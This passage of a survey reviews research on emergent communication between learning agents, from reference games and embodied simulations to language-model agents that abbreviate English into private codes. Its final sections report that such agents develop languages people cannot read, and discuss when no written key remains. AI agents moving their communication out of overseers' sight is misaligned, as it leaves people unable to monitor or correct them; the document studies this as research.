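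The numbers in this example are invented. A listener must fetch a package from one of eight shelves. A speaker that cannot move sees which shelf holds it. In warehouse A, the listener has time to check only two or three shelves. In warehouse B, the listener has a scanner that finds most packages without the speaker's help. The score is the share of packages fetched.

| Test (invented numbers) | Warehouse A | Warehouse B |
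|---|---|---|
| Silent team, smaller network | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Silent team, same network as the learners | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Oracle channel | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Scripted sender | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Learned sender, average of 20 runs | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Learned sender, messages scrambled | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Speakers with other runs' listeners | 0.20 | 0.85 |

A researcher who compared the learned sender in warehouse B only with the smaller silent network would report a gain of 0.09 from communication. With networks of equal size the gain is 0.01, and scrambling the messages changes nothing. The researcher could have spotted the problem at step 2 from the gap of 0.03 between the silent team and the oracle, and removing the scanner would fix it.

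In warehouse A, the oracle beats the silent team by 0.58 and the scripted sender beats it by 0.54, so the channel is adequate. The learned teams average 0.67, but thirteen runs score about 0.85 and the other seven about 0.33. Scrambling the messages cuts the thirteen to 0.14, well below the silent team, because their listeners go straight to whichever shelf the message indicates. It leaves the other seven unchanged. So thirteen teams are communicating, and the other seven are false negatives, since the same world and channel supported a code in the other runs. When paired with senders they did not train with, the thirteen listeners succeed about one time in eight, as expected if each pair assigned its symbols to shelves arbitrarily.

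Even after 20 runs with 13 successes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. If it is 65%, all the runs in a three-run study would succeed 27% of the time, and the study might report that the agents reliably learn to communicate.

### A floor and a ceiling in a real experiment

*HiComm* (Zhao, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports results for teams that cannot communicate and for teams in which each agent receives its teammates' full observations. The silent teams keep their message inputs, which are filled with zeros. *HiComm*'s own agents learn what to ask and whom to ask, but do not invent symbols. The receiver picks a topic and then a teammate, and the teammate returns an exact entry from its own observations.

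In one of their benchmarks, six attackers spread through a simulated computer network against defenders whose policy is fixed. The table gives the average reward under two versions of PPO. In IPPO each agent learns its own value estimate, and in MAPPO the agents train with a shared one. CACOM and T2MAC are earlier methods for learning to communicate.

| Team | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 1,436 | 990 |
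| CACOM | 1,517 | 1,692 |
| T2MAC | 1,623 | 1,554 |
| HiComm | 1,527 | 1,941 |
| Full observations | 1,763 | 2,110 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that under MAPPO, HiComm closes about 85% of the gap between a silent team, which earned 990, and a team with full observations. But a silent team trained with IPPO earned 1,436, so 990 is not the best a silent team can do. Measured from 1,436, HiComm under MAPPO closes 75% of the gap. Under IPPO, HiComm closes 28% of the gap, and T2MAC does better.

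They also counted successful attacks of the final, most damaging kind, reasoning that a team could inflate its reward with lesser actions but could not inflate this count that way. Over 100 episodes with MAPPO, the silent team made 232 such attacks, HiComm 246 and the team with full observations 497. HiComm nearly doubled the reward but closed only about 5% of the gap in attacks between the silent team and the team with full observations, so most of the additional reward probably came from other actions.

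The StarCraft results include a likely false negative. With one of the game's three armies, the silent team scored 16.3 using QMIX, a value-based method, and the team with full observations scored 17.8. CACOM and T2MAC scored 14.5 and 14.1, less than the silent team. A researcher who had tried only those two might have concluded that messages didn't help there, but HiComm scored 17.4. The tables don't report the spread between runs, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. None of the ablations scrambles a trained team's messages.

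### What structure in the messages can tell

Researchers often also score how compositional a code is, usually by its topographic similarity. For every pair of objects, they count how many attributes differ and how many edits it takes to turn one object's message into the other's. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between these two sets of counts, so it is high when similar objects have similar messages.

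Topographic similarity measures how closely differences between messages track differences between the objects they describe. Suppose a speaker labels a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square AA, AB, BA and BB, respectively. The first symbol gives the colour, the second gives the shape, and the score is 1. If the messages for the two blue objects are swapped, the first symbol still gives the colour, but B in second place means "square" after A and "circle" after B, and the score drops to −0.5. Agents that share either code win every round, so a low score is not evidence against communication. A high score is not evidence for it, because the calculation doesn't involve the listener.

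A score below 1 can also be hard to interpret. Many perfectly regular codes don't reach 1, so *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) reports scores as a fraction of what a perfect code would get on the same objects. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) criticizes the measure for treating some kinds of variation as a lack of structure, although natural languages can be full of homonyms and still be compositional. In *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025), most emergent codes scored lower than natural languages, but one reached 0.507, within the natural range.

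Many researchers want compositional codes because they expect such codes to work for new combinations of attributes. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*. A speaker saw two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values, and a listener had to name the value of each. The researchers held back 10% of the combinations for the test. With two attributes of 10 values each, the agents got none of the new combinations right, but with 100 values each they got nearly all of them right. Accuracy depended on the variety of combinations as well as the number of examples. With 10,000 examples from worlds with 100, 140 and 200 values per attribute, accuracy on new combinations was 92.7%, 66.7% and 22.8%. The researchers warn against concluding from a tiny world that networks cannot generalise.

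In one study of 141 settings, each pairing a world with a channel, compositional codes did not generalise better than others. The study measured compositionality with topographic similarity and two new measures. One of these, positional disentanglement, is high when each position in a message refers to a single attribute. Only four settings had any measure that correlated significantly with accuracy on new combinations of attributes. With three tests per setting at the 1% level, chance would produce about four significant correlations. In one setting, codes with over 98% accuracy on new combinations had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64.

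A high score indicated good generalization only for positional disentanglement. Of the codes scoring above 0.5 on that measure, 90% were more than 80% accurate on new combinations, compared with 11% of the codes scoring above 0.5 on topographic similarity.

Scrambling part of a message shows how a code can generalise without being fully regular. Chaabouni and colleagues took a three-symbol code with over 99% accuracy and shuffled the symbols in two of the three positions across messages. The listener got the first attribute right 89% of the time from the last symbol alone, and the second attribute right 68% of the time from the middle symbol alone. The first symbol was almost useless by itself but resolved the remaining ambiguities. In another code, equally accurate but with a low score, the listener got neither attribute right more than 8% of the time from any single symbol.

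However, newcomers learned regular codes more easily. The researchers froze speakers whose codes generalised well and trained new listeners on their messages. In one setting, topographic similarity correlated with the new listener's learning speed at 0.87 when the new listener had the same kind of network as the old one, 0.71 when it had a smaller version and 0.35 when it had a different design.

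## Worlds with bodies, space and time

A reference game ends after one message and one choice. The speaker has nothing to do but speak, and the listener can't walk over and look. Many researchers suspect that a code formed this way will lack much of what makes human language useful, so they have put their agents into worlds with room to move and time to run out of. They describe these worlds as naturalistic, situated or embodied. The words cover several features, which a designer can add one by one:

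- Agents can move. They can find things out for themselves, or show each other things by where they go, so a message has competition.
- A task takes many steps. A listener can start acting on half a message, and waiting for the rest uses up time.
- Both agents can speak. Each has to produce a code and understand one, and nothing guarantees that the two match.
- Agents are ignorant because they can't see everything. In a reference game the rules fix who knows what, but with limited sight this changes whenever an agent takes a step.
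- Talk is optional at most moments. A silent team can do part of the task, so agents must also learn when a message matters.
- Partners change. A code that only one partner understands is no longer enough.

Van Eecke and Beuls list two-way speech and a population of partners among the conditions for a human-like language. They also require that only the agents who took part in a conversation learn from how it went.

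### Private goals on a flat plane

Mordatch and Abbeel put their agents on a flat plane with coloured landmarks. Each agent has a private goal with three parts: an action (go to, look at or do nothing), a place, and the agent that should act. The red agent's goal may be something that only the blue agent can do, but the blue agent can't see that goal. Since the team shares one reward, the red agent has to tell the blue agent what to do.

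Two design choices largely determine what the agents need to communicate. Goals always lie on landmarks, which every agent can see, so naming the landmark is enough. Each agent also sees the plane from its own randomly rotated angle, so a word like "topmost" would mean something different to each one. The designers had thus ruled out directions, which is partly why the agents ended up naming landmarks by colour.

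In the main experiments the agents couldn't see each other. On new worlds they scored −0.392 with symbols and −0.920 without, where closer to zero is better. The agents without symbols all walked to the middle of the landmarks, which is sensible when any landmark might be the target.

The agents had 20 symbols. When Mordatch and Abbeel tried a smaller limit, training got stuck with several concepts sharing a symbol. They kept the limit at 20 and added a reward that favours popular symbols. Each time an agent sends symbol $k$, the team receives $\log p_k$, with

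$$p_k = \frac{n_k}{n + \alpha - 1}.$$

Here $n$ counts every symbol sent so far, $n_k$ counts only the uses of symbol $k$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The logarithm is negative, so it acts as a penalty, which is larger for rare symbols. Suppose two synonyms each make up a tenth of all utterances. The penalty per use is then about $\ln 10 = 2.30$. If the agents use only one of the synonyms, it makes up a fifth of all utterances and the penalty per use falls to about 1.61.

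Mordatch and Abbeel credit this pressure with producing words for parts of a goal, but the formula alone doesn't favour such words. Take two actions and three landmarks, all equally likely. With a separate symbol for each of the six goals, a message loses about $\ln 6 = 1.79$. With a verb followed by a colour, it loses about $\ln 4 + \ln 6 = 3.18$, because the loss applies to both symbols. The limit of 20 symbols matters more, since three agents, three actions and three landmarks give up to 27 combinations, too many for each to have its own symbol. Training the agents on many kinds of world at once, the other cause that Mordatch and Abbeel name, is probably important too. Some worlds had a single landmark or a single action, so one simple word was enough, and the agents could reuse those words in more complex worlds.

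Pairs of agents formed two-word phrases, with a symbol for "go to" followed by a symbol for the landmark's colour. This order came from the physics of the environment, since the listener headed for the middle of the landmarks on hearing "go to" and turned towards the right one when it heard the colour. A reference game gives no reason to prefer one order, because the listener doesn't act until the message is complete. In groups of three, the agents also formed symbols for one another, distinct from those for landmarks of the same colours. These longer phrases had no fixed order. For example, one agent sent "go to", "red", "blue agent", while another sent "red agent", "green", "look at". An agent did not need to communicate a goal that it had to carry out itself.

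The agents' language was of limited use in worlds they had not met in training. When two landmarks had the named colour, the listener walked to a point between them. When two agents gave one listener conflicting orders, it compromised in the same way and carried out neither. A person would have asked which was meant. The listener could also send messages, but asking a question had never been useful in training.

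Mordatch and Abbeel then removed the symbols and varied what the agents could see. When agents could see where a partner was looking, the agent with the goal looked at the landmark to point it out. When they could see only positions, it walked to the landmark to lead its partner there, though it got no direct reward for going. When the partner could neither see nor hear, the agent pushed it. Mordatch and Abbeel illustrate these strategies but don't compare their performance with that of symbols, so the experiment shows that agents can use their bodies in place of symbols but not how well this works.

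The training was less natural than the simulated world. All agents ran one shared policy, and the learning signal flowed back through both the simulated physics and the messages. Agents also earned an extra reward for guessing one another's goals, which encourages speakers to be clear. So although the results are good evidence of the form a code takes in such a world, they are weak evidence that the need to communicate alone would have produced it.

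### Games that a silent team can half play

Mordatch and Abbeel's agents needed to communicate in nearly every episode. *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments* (Wolff, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) presents two games in which communication is useful only occasionally. In Multi-Agent Pong, two agents move up and down to stop two balls from getting past them. In Collectors, two agents move around a plane to pick up targets, each with a countdown. In both games, an agent sees the balls or targets but not its partner. It earns 1 for each catch, and if the team misses one, both agents lose 1 and the game ends. At each step, the agents exchange short messages drawn from three symbols in Pong and four in Collectors.

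In Pong, teams without a communication channel levelled off at a reward of about 25, while teams with one passed 100. In Collectors, teams without one reached about 10 and teams with one reached up to 40. Longer messages did not help in Pong, and they slowed learning in Collectors because each extra symbol multiplies the number of outputs an agent has to try.

The silent teams may have had an unnecessary handicap. Both agents are copies of one network without memory, and they can't see each other. Unless something in their observations distinguishes them, they can't agree that one guards the top and the other the bottom. Some of the channel's benefit in these games may come from letting the agents choose roles, which they could do without it if each had an index number.

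To find out when messages mattered, Wolff and colleagues replaced the incoming message at each moment of a game with every alternative and measured how much the listener's action probabilities changed. They then played new games with noise in place of messages, either only at moments when the listener was sensitive to the message, only at the other moments, or throughout. The table gives the average game length in steps.

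| Game and message length | No noise | Noise at insensitive moments | Noise at sensitive moments | Noise throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 1 symbol | 844.0 | 803.1 | 443.9 | 460.4 |
| Pong, 2 symbols | 814.9 | 809.6 | 438.8 | 427.4 |
| Pong, 3 symbols | 876.3 | 845.9 | 379.3 | 436.7 |
| Collectors, 1 symbol | 231.1 | 256.4 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Collectors, 2 symbols | 187.0 | 180.5 | 55.0 | 52.8 |
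| Collectors, 3 symbols | 144.7 | 150.6 | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| Collectors, 4 symbols | 99.4 | 84.9 | 83.4 | 76.2 |

Noise in the messages hurt the agents almost only at the sensitive moments. In Collectors with one symbol, noise at those moments cut the game to a fifth of its length, and noise at other times did no harm. With four symbols, the agents played worse even without noise, and adding it made little difference.

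Some of this follows from the method. The moments were chosen because messages make no difference to the listener then, so noise can hardly hurt. The table does show that agents learned to disregard the channel for part of the game, although sending messages carried no penalty. Wolff and colleagues conclude that agents use language only when they need to coordinate. A more direct test would sort the moments by the state of the game, for instance by whether one agent could reach both balls in time, and check whether messages affect the agents' actions less in the easy states. The measurements also cover only listening. The agents send symbols at every step, so they learned to be selective only as listeners.

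Wolff and colleagues also trained classifiers on the messages sent at sensitive moments. In Pong, a classifier could tell which agent was higher up about 70% of the time from the messages alone (chance is 50%), and about 90% of the time when it also had one agent's observations. In Collectors, the messages revealed which target each agent would head for up to 79% of the time. No classifier was given only the observations, so the higher figures don't show how much the messages added.

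### Foraging with a narrow view

Pong's rules hide an agent's partner from it. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Foraging Games, in which what an agent knows depends more on where it stands. The games take place on a five-by-five grid, and each agent sees only the three-by-three block of cells around it. Two items lie on the grid, and both agents must pick up the right one at the same moment. At every step, each agent sends one of four symbols. The agents have separate networks, share no learning signal and learn only from reward, which makes learning much harder than it is for Mordatch and Abbeel's agents.

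In the score game, the right item is the one with the higher score, and each agent learns the score of only one item. The reward for success is 1 plus a bonus for speed, and the reward for failure is −1. The test uses scores that did not appear in training.

In the order game, the agents must collect two items in the order they appeared. The agents start on opposite sides and can't move for the first six steps, during which the items appear one after the other, each in view of at least one agent. Afterwards they can walk, but a message gets through only when they stand in adjacent cells. This rule forces displacement, because the agents can talk about the items' appearance only after it has happened.

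Two agents that don't communicate can still succeed some of the time in either game. In the score game, suppose each agent goes to the item whose score it knows if that score is in the upper half of the range, and otherwise looks for the other item. When one score is high and the other low, which happens half the time, both agents go to the right item. When both are high, each agent goes to its own item and they never meet. In the order game, agents can use the same strategy by treating an item that appeared in the first three steps like one with a high score. This succeeds in 9 of 15 cases (60%) if the agents can find the items.

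Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues therefore compared teams on episodes in which both scores were high, so that neither agent could infer much from its own score. Agents that could talk but not see each other succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 60% for agents that could see each other but not talk and 40% for agents that could do neither. Watching a partner move was clearly a side channel, though it helped less than talking. Because the episodes were selected, the 45-point gap between agents that could only talk and those that could do neither doesn't measure the value of communication over the whole game. The experiment also didn't include a team that could both see and talk, so it doesn't show what symbols add for agents that can already watch each other.

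### A language that its own speaker can't understand

In the foraging study, two agents trained together on the score game succeeded 98.7% of the time with each other, but an agent paired with a copy of itself succeeded only 6.5% of the time. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues call the first pairing cross-play and the second self-play, whereas Chirra and colleagues count playing with a training partner as self-play.

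The failure occurs because agent 1 speaks code A and understands code B, while agent 2 speaks B and understands A. Nothing required agent 1 to understand A, so when two copies of agent 1 are paired, both speak A and neither understands it. In a reference game with fixed roles, each agent only speaks or only listens, so the question of whether it understands its own code wouldn't arise.

Adding a third agent nearly removed the problem. When three agents trained in changing pairs, success with a copy rose to 94.4%, and success with one another stayed at 97.7%. Agent 3 has to understand both 1 and 2, so 1 and 2 must speak in much the same way. Since agent 1 understands 2, it also understands itself. This reasoning fails if listeners learn to interpret each speaker differently, which sometimes happens. In an earlier study cited by Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues, larger groups spoke less alike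 because listeners adapted to each speaker. They suggest that the results differ partly because communication in that study went only one way. Letting each agent in a pair play some training episodes with a copy of itself also worked, with 96.8% success both with copies and with each other.

In one experiment, fifteen agents in a ring each trained only with their two neighbours. When the agents also played with copies of themselves, both the similarity of their codes and their success in communicating fell gradually with distance around the ring. Without this self-play, an agent's messages could resemble those of an agent it had never trained with more than those of its neighbours. Agents two places apart share a listener, so they are under pressure to send similar messages, while neighbours only have to understand each other.

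### Five claims about language

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues claim that their agents' codes have five hallmarks of human language, but the evidence is uneven. It is strong for interchangeability (agents can understand what they themselves say), because pairing an agent with its copy tests this directly. It is fair for arbitrariness, since two partners used different symbols in the same situations and still worked together.

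The evidence for cultural transmission is the gradual change around the ring, which shows that conventions spread between agents that never met. But cultural transmission usually means that newcomers learn a code others already have, and here all fifteen agents learned at the same time from scratch.

The study's evidence for compositionality is topographic similarity, which rose with group size, though not steadily, and was 0.31 for three agents with four symbols. That score gives little information about whether messages are built from reusable parts, and the study does not test whether listeners understand new combinations of familiar parts.

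The order game was built to test displacement, and groups of three succeeded in it 97.5% of the time. A simple classifier could recover from the messages, better than chance, when and where an item had appeared. The timing information refers to the past, because no message could get through until the items had appeared, but the position information may not, since an agent may still see an item while it talks to its neighbour. A larger worry is that the same memory drives an agent's actions and its messages, so the messages could carry this information even if no agent used it, as in Lowe and colleagues' payoff games. Unused messages are unlikely here, because the success rate is far above the 60% that the simple silent rule could reach. But the study reports neither a silent team nor a test with scrambled messages for the order game, and either would settle the matter.

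Older work has a cleaner case of displacement. *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, a review by Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), describes an experiment by Schulz and colleagues (2012) in which mobile robots explored an office. When two robots met, they agreed on a name for the spot. They then agreed on words for distances and directions between named places, and used those words to name places that neither had visited. Later exploration gave some of these names a location. The researchers had scripted the sequence of games, so the robots did not come to this by themselves.

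The foraging codes worked well only on the small grid where the agents learned them. Success in the score game fell from 96.4% on the training grid to 33.3% on a nine-by-nine grid, and success in the order game fell from 97.1% to 17.9% on a seven-by-seven grid. A single obstacle in the middle cut success in the order game to 27.5%. These tests don't separate failures of communication from failures of navigation, although the obstacle results suggest that navigation was a large part of the problem.

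### Indoors, with a camera

Grids and planes leave out most visual detail. *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* (Patel, Wani and colleagues, 2021) studies emergent communication in 3D scans of real buildings. A navigator with a colour and depth camera has to find a series of coloured cylinders in a given order. A second agent has no body but can see a map of the walls, the cylinders and the navigator's position. Only the navigator knows which colour comes next. The agents exchange two rounds of messages at each step.

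In one version a message is two freely chosen numbers, and in the other it is two weights, adding up to 1, on two "words" whose meanings the receiver learns. Patel and colleagues compared these teams with a silent navigator, with teams whose messages were random, and, as an oracle channel, with a single agent that had the map itself. They trained on three cylinders. The score in the last column is lower for teams that take detours.

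| Team | Found, 1 cylinder | Found, 3 cylinders | 3 cylinders, adjusted for detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 56% | 26% | 16% |
| Random messages | 50–59% | 24–28% | 16–18% |
| Two free numbers | 87% | 63% | 39% |
| Two weighted words | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| One agent with the map | 89% | 70% | 52% |

The channel helped a great deal, and the team with weighted words found as many cylinders as an agent that could read the map. The messages were also fairly easy to interpret. A classifier could tell from the free numbers, 69.7% of the time, which of eight colours the navigator was looking for. The reply gave that cylinder's rough position from the navigator's point of view. In the two-word version, the first word meant "behind you", "close in front" or "further in front" when its weight was low, middling or high, respectively.

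Two tests showed that the navigator relied on its camera over its partner's messages when it could see a cylinder. Replacing the messages with noise whenever the cylinder was in view made no difference, and when Patel and colleagues put a wrong cylinder into the scene without changing the map, the share found fell to 29%. Wolff and colleagues' agents similarly ignored messages that they had no use for. Most of the code's distinctions concern places in front of the navigator, even though it might be able to see these for itself, probably because a cylinder can lie straight ahead and behind a wall.

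In this world, Patel and colleagues first tried discrete symbols, but the agents couldn't learn. The agents also failed to learn when the navigator's position was hidden from the partner with the map, perhaps because working out where someone is from what they see is itself a hard problem. They succeeded when the messages were continuous numbers and the learning signal passed between the two agents. Lazaridou and Baroni's objection that such channels make two agents into something like one network applies here. The language was therefore less natural than in the Foraging Games, although the scenery was more natural.

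Later simulators offer larger and faster worlds. *SimWorld-Robotics* (2025) puts robots into photorealistic city streets with people in them, and notes that existing tests of robots working together don't cover communication in large urban spaces. But its robots follow instructions and don't invent a code. *SPEAR* (2026) runs on Unreal Engine, a system for building video games, and can control people, cars and robots in the same scene. It too is a tool for other researchers, not an experiment on communication.

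### The argument for naturalism

Those who favour such worlds argue that the conditions under which a code forms determine its character. Human language formed among people who moved around, saw only part of their surroundings, worked together and talked to many others. Simulated worlds can include these conditions, which reference games leave out. Supporters therefore expect codes that form in such worlds to be more like human language and more informative about how it began.

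The first premise is the best supported. Kalinowska and colleagues' listeners asked for less when asking took time, and Mordatch and Abbeel's agents put the verb first because a listener could then start moving before hearing the rest. But Zubek and colleagues point out that every learning method also favours some codes over others, and a richer world doesn't remove that bias.

The second premise is a historical claim that a simulation can't confirm. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues take it from linguistics and anthropology, and acknowledge that no direct evidence survives from the earliest stages. It also fits their own design awkwardly, because a designer who wants symbols to form often has to remove something that people had. Early humans could presumably see each other, but the Foraging Games make partners invisible so that gestures can't replace symbols. Mordatch and Abbeel hide their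 agents from one another for the same reason.

Zubek and colleagues give the most thorough critique of what reference games leave out, and they list three simplifications. First, symbols come ready-made, so the models don't show how a sound or gesture becomes a symbol. Second, messages only describe the world, although people also use language to guide what they do together. Third, meaning is reduced to a lookup table from signals to things.

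It is less clear that the worlds in this section put these things back. They all have a separate channel only for messages, and where the symbols are discrete, the designers fixed their number in advance: 20 for Mordatch and Abbeel, three and four for Wolff and colleagues, and four in the Foraging Games. Zubek and colleagues prefer a 2016 experiment by Grouchy and others, in which the world contains only robots. The robots can't see each other but can hear a continuous tone from any that are nearby. There is no reward, but two robots that meet produce offspring, so robots that are good at meeting multiply. Most populations evolved a tone that varied with the robot's position along one axis. In some, each robot's tone later came to depend on the other's, so the two steered each other together in a kind of dialogue that no table of meanings would describe.

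There is some evidence that a richer world helps agents generalise. Zubek and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which an agent carrying out written instructions coped better with new combinations when it saw the world in 3D, from its own position, and could look around. That agent was learning to follow a human language, though, so the result may not carry over to agents that have to invent one.

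### What a small world does better

Even if one accepts all of the premises, it is hard to tell which feature of a rich world caused an effect. If Wolff and colleagues' agents attend to messages selectively, the cause could be the balls, the hidden partner, the lack of memory or the game's abrupt ending. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, which mainly studies whether agents come to refer to themselves, deliberately uses an abstract environment so that whatever emerges can come only from the task.

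Two agents each have a private state with three possible values, which they see only at the first of ten steps. At every step, each agent chooses one action that depends on its own state and one that depends on its partner's. It can also send one of six symbols or stay silent, and in the main experiments sending a symbol carries a small penalty. The environment has no spatial layout or visual scene. Agents chose the correct action for their partner's state 91.1% of the time with messages and 33.3% without, which is chance level. The codes were again specific to the pairs that developed them. When agents from different runs were paired, messages didn't improve performance on average, and they worsened it in 51 of 90 pairings.

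The small world allowed unusually sharp controls. Each agent received an echo of its own last message, which the program sometimes corrupted. After a corrupted echo, the agent's probability of speaking at the next step rose by 0.23. To check whether any extra input would have this effect, the researchers trained other agents with an echo of their own symbol from a different episode, with the same statistics. Those agents learned the task as well as the others but did not respond to a mismatch. The original agents also spoke up less when a correction was less useful. When the error came at step 1, the probability of speaking rose by 0.36, and a correction raised the partner's accuracy by 0.25. At step 3 both figures were below 0.03, because the partner already knew the state. Running the same control indoors, with cameras, would also require matching the episodes in every other respect.

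This environment shows that a designer can include several of the features listed at the start of this section without giving the agents bodies. It has many steps, both agents speak, and silence is often the better choice.

Another objection is the amount of computing needed. Wolff and colleagues trained for 600 million steps to get two agents to share two balls. The Foraging Games used up to two billion steps on a grid of 25 cells, which took about 16 hours for a pair and up to three days for a group of fifteen. Patel and colleagues were limited to 50 million steps. *SPEAR* can render 73 large images a second, about ten times as fast as earlier tools of its kind. At that rate, one copy of the simulator would need eight days to draw 50 million views and more than ten months to draw two billion. Researchers can use smaller images and run many copies at once, so the obstacle is mainly money.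 But money spent on rendering isn't available for repeated runs, and codes vary so much from run to run that researchers can learn little from only a few.

The last objection is that small embodied worlds are still hand-built. Mordatch and Abbeel chose the rotated views that ruled out "left" and "right", and the Foraging Games have a built-in rule that agents can talk only when adjacent. If a code then refers to colours or to the past, the designers had already made those things worth mentioning. The result is still informative because the agents had to find a code, but displacement in the order game is evidence about learning and doesn't explain why humans came to talk about the past.

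Zubek and colleagues write that progress does not depend on making existing models more complex or fitting them to more complex environments, and they grant that isolating one influence makes a model easier to interpret. Yet they end by recommending embodied and situated models. These positions are consistent if the aim is to remove assumptions rather than add detail to the environment. By that standard, Grouchy's empty plane is a larger step than Patel and colleagues' scanned buildings.

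The strongest argument for embodied worlds is that their features can combine to produce pressures that nobody explicitly designed. In Floreano and colleagues' experiment with evolved robots, signalling was a disadvantage because space around the food was limited, and some robots learned to hide their lights behind it. Adding one feature at a time to a reference game could miss such effects, because a feature may have no effect on its own. A designer can look for them by starting with the full world and removing features.

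## Agents that already have a language

The earlier agents started with symbols that meant nothing, whereas large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, start with English. If one copy of a model writes "the goal is behind door 3", another copy opens door 3, and neither had to learn a shared code first. This removes the joint exploration problem, in which neither speaker nor listener gains by using the symbols before the other does.

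Giving agents a language doesn't change the value of communication, which depends on the environment. A clear English sentence is worth nothing if it describes something the listener can already see. Designers who want language models to talk therefore have to give them different information, for instance by making one a planner and another a builder. Suppose there are three kinds of roof. The planner knows which one the client refuses, and the builder can see that the yard has materials for only two. Without a message, the builder picks one of those two, and the client accepts it 2/3 of the time. If the planner names the refused roof, the builder can always pick one the client accepts, so the channel adds 1/3 to the success rate. A report from the builder on what is in the yard would add nothing, because the builder makes the choice.

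Agents that share a language also share habits. If the drawing leaves the door's colour blank, two copies of one model may well choose the same colour because they learned from the same text. A baseline without communication should therefore use the same language model as the communicating team, or it will miss what the copies can agree on without exchanging messages.

### When a private code pays for itself

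Since English already works, the open question is why agents would ever leave it. Suppose an English instruction takes $L$ tokens (the fragments of words in which these models read and write) and a coded one takes $\ell$. Each token costs $c$. Agreeing on the code takes $K$ tokens, once. The code also causes an extra misunderstanding with probability $\varepsilon$, which costs $d$. Over $N$ rounds, the code pays if

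$$N\,[\,c\,(L-\ell) - \varepsilon d\,] > cK.$$

Suppose the planner's instruction takes 40 tokens in English and 4 in code, and the agents need 300 tokens to agree on the code. If the code causes no misunderstandings, it saves tokens overall from the ninth round. If the reward drops by 1 for a wrong roof and by 0.001 for each token, the code saves 0.036 per round. If the code also raises the error rate by 1.8 percentage points, that saving halves and the code breaks even in the seventeenth round. At 3.6 points or more, it never breaks even. Without a token penalty, the code never improves the reward.

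A penalty on message length changed the networks of the agents trained from scratch in earlier sections. A language model's network usually stays fixed while it plays, so a penalty can change its messages only if the model reads about the penalty or sees its consequences, and then acts on that information. Alternatively, researchers can train the model on the penalty or keep only the messages that do well under it.

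### A doctor, a stranger and a sick cube

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), a platform for building games in which language models must talk, is the most direct test of what pushes them away from English. Its main scenario involves a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that gives off sounds and colours. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes how the Veyru falls ill on a visit to Earth, and a stranger who knows nothing of its anatomy calls an expert doctor. The stranger can see the symptoms and how the patient responds to each treatment, but only the doctor knows what they mean.

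Information has to flow both ways, unlike in the roof example. The doctor's best instruction depends on the symptoms, and the stranger's best action depends on the instruction. The Veyru also gets sicker while the two talk, so long messages harm it. Similarly, asking for a message in Kalinowska and colleagues' maze used up a move.

Another scenario on the platform is a game of spot the difference. In the usual two-player version, each player has one of two nearly identical pictures, and they can find the differences only by describing what they see to each other. By default, agents on the platform can't run code or reach anything outside it, which closes most of the side channels a capable language model might otherwise find.

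The agents began in plain English, with no instruction to encode their messages and no one to hide them from. Over repeated rounds they moved away from English, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that people could not understand the resulting languages. *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a news report on the work, gives the example of an instruction that began as a full sentence and had shrunk to "@D8fB" several rounds later. The other agent understood and acted on it.

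New languages appeared only under certain conditions:

- The agents were under pressure to communicate efficiently.
- They had a "postmortem" between rounds, in which they could discuss what had happened and agree on conventions.
- The models behind them were among the most capable available.

These conditions fit the inequality well. Pressure for efficiency makes $c$ positive. The postmortem lets the agents agree on a code while no patient is waiting, so $K$ is close to zero. A more capable model presumably makes fewer mistakes with an unfamiliar code, which lowers $\varepsilon$. But the postmortem also gives the agents a chance to work out why the last patient died, and an agent that reflected on this alone might start to abbreviate too. Giving some teams a private review and others a joint one would separate the effect of reflection from the effect of agreeing on words.

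Agents could learn a code under looser conditions than they needed to invent one. New agents picked up an existing language just by seeing it used, and they took an active part in learning it. Weaker models managed this too, although they could not have invented the language. So weaker models mainly struggle to devise a code and get a partner to adopt it, and have much less trouble using one. Chauhan and Bera found something similar with robot arms, where a speaker did far better when its listener already acted on a code.

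Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the potential for cumulative cultural evolution, in which each generation builds on what it inherits. A weaker model using a stronger model's code is good evidence of inheritance. Cumulative evolution also requires the models that inherit the code to improve it and pass on the improved version, so the researchers are right to claim only the potential for it.

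### Shorthand or a new language?

A string like "@D8fB" could be a new word, or it could be English with most of the letters missing. Suppose, for illustration, that D stood for "dim", 8 for the number of seconds, f for "front" and B for "blue". Someone who received "dim the front blue light for eight seconds" every few minutes would soon accept the short form. People abbreviate this way in prescriptions and knitting patterns. Nobody else can read the result without the key, so a code that people can't understand could be either a new word or shortened English.

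The platform's languages are compositional and "morphologically productive", meaning that agents can build new forms from existing pieces, as English speakers do with "un-" or "-ness". This would be striking in agents trained from scratch. Kottur and colleagues got reusable parts only after shrinking the vocabulary and removing the answerer's memory. But a language model starts with English, and a shorthand that replaces English piece by piece inherits English's parts and its rules for combining them.

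Better evidence that the agents have done more than abbreviate English would be a distinction in their code that is absent from the English original. For example, they might come to use one sign for a combination of symptom, stage of illness and treatment that English can express only in a sentence. Another test is to give a fresh copy of the model the coded messages without the earlier rounds. If it can expand them correctly, the code is probably close enough to English to be decoded from a knowledge of English alone.

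How agents come to share a code affects whether anyone else can read their messages. If agents agree on a shorthand in their postmortems, in English, anyone who keeps the postmortems can look up what it means. But agents that learn a code from usage alone leave no such record. A code that has passed through a few new agents and changed on the way may have no written key at all, even if it began as an abbreviation.

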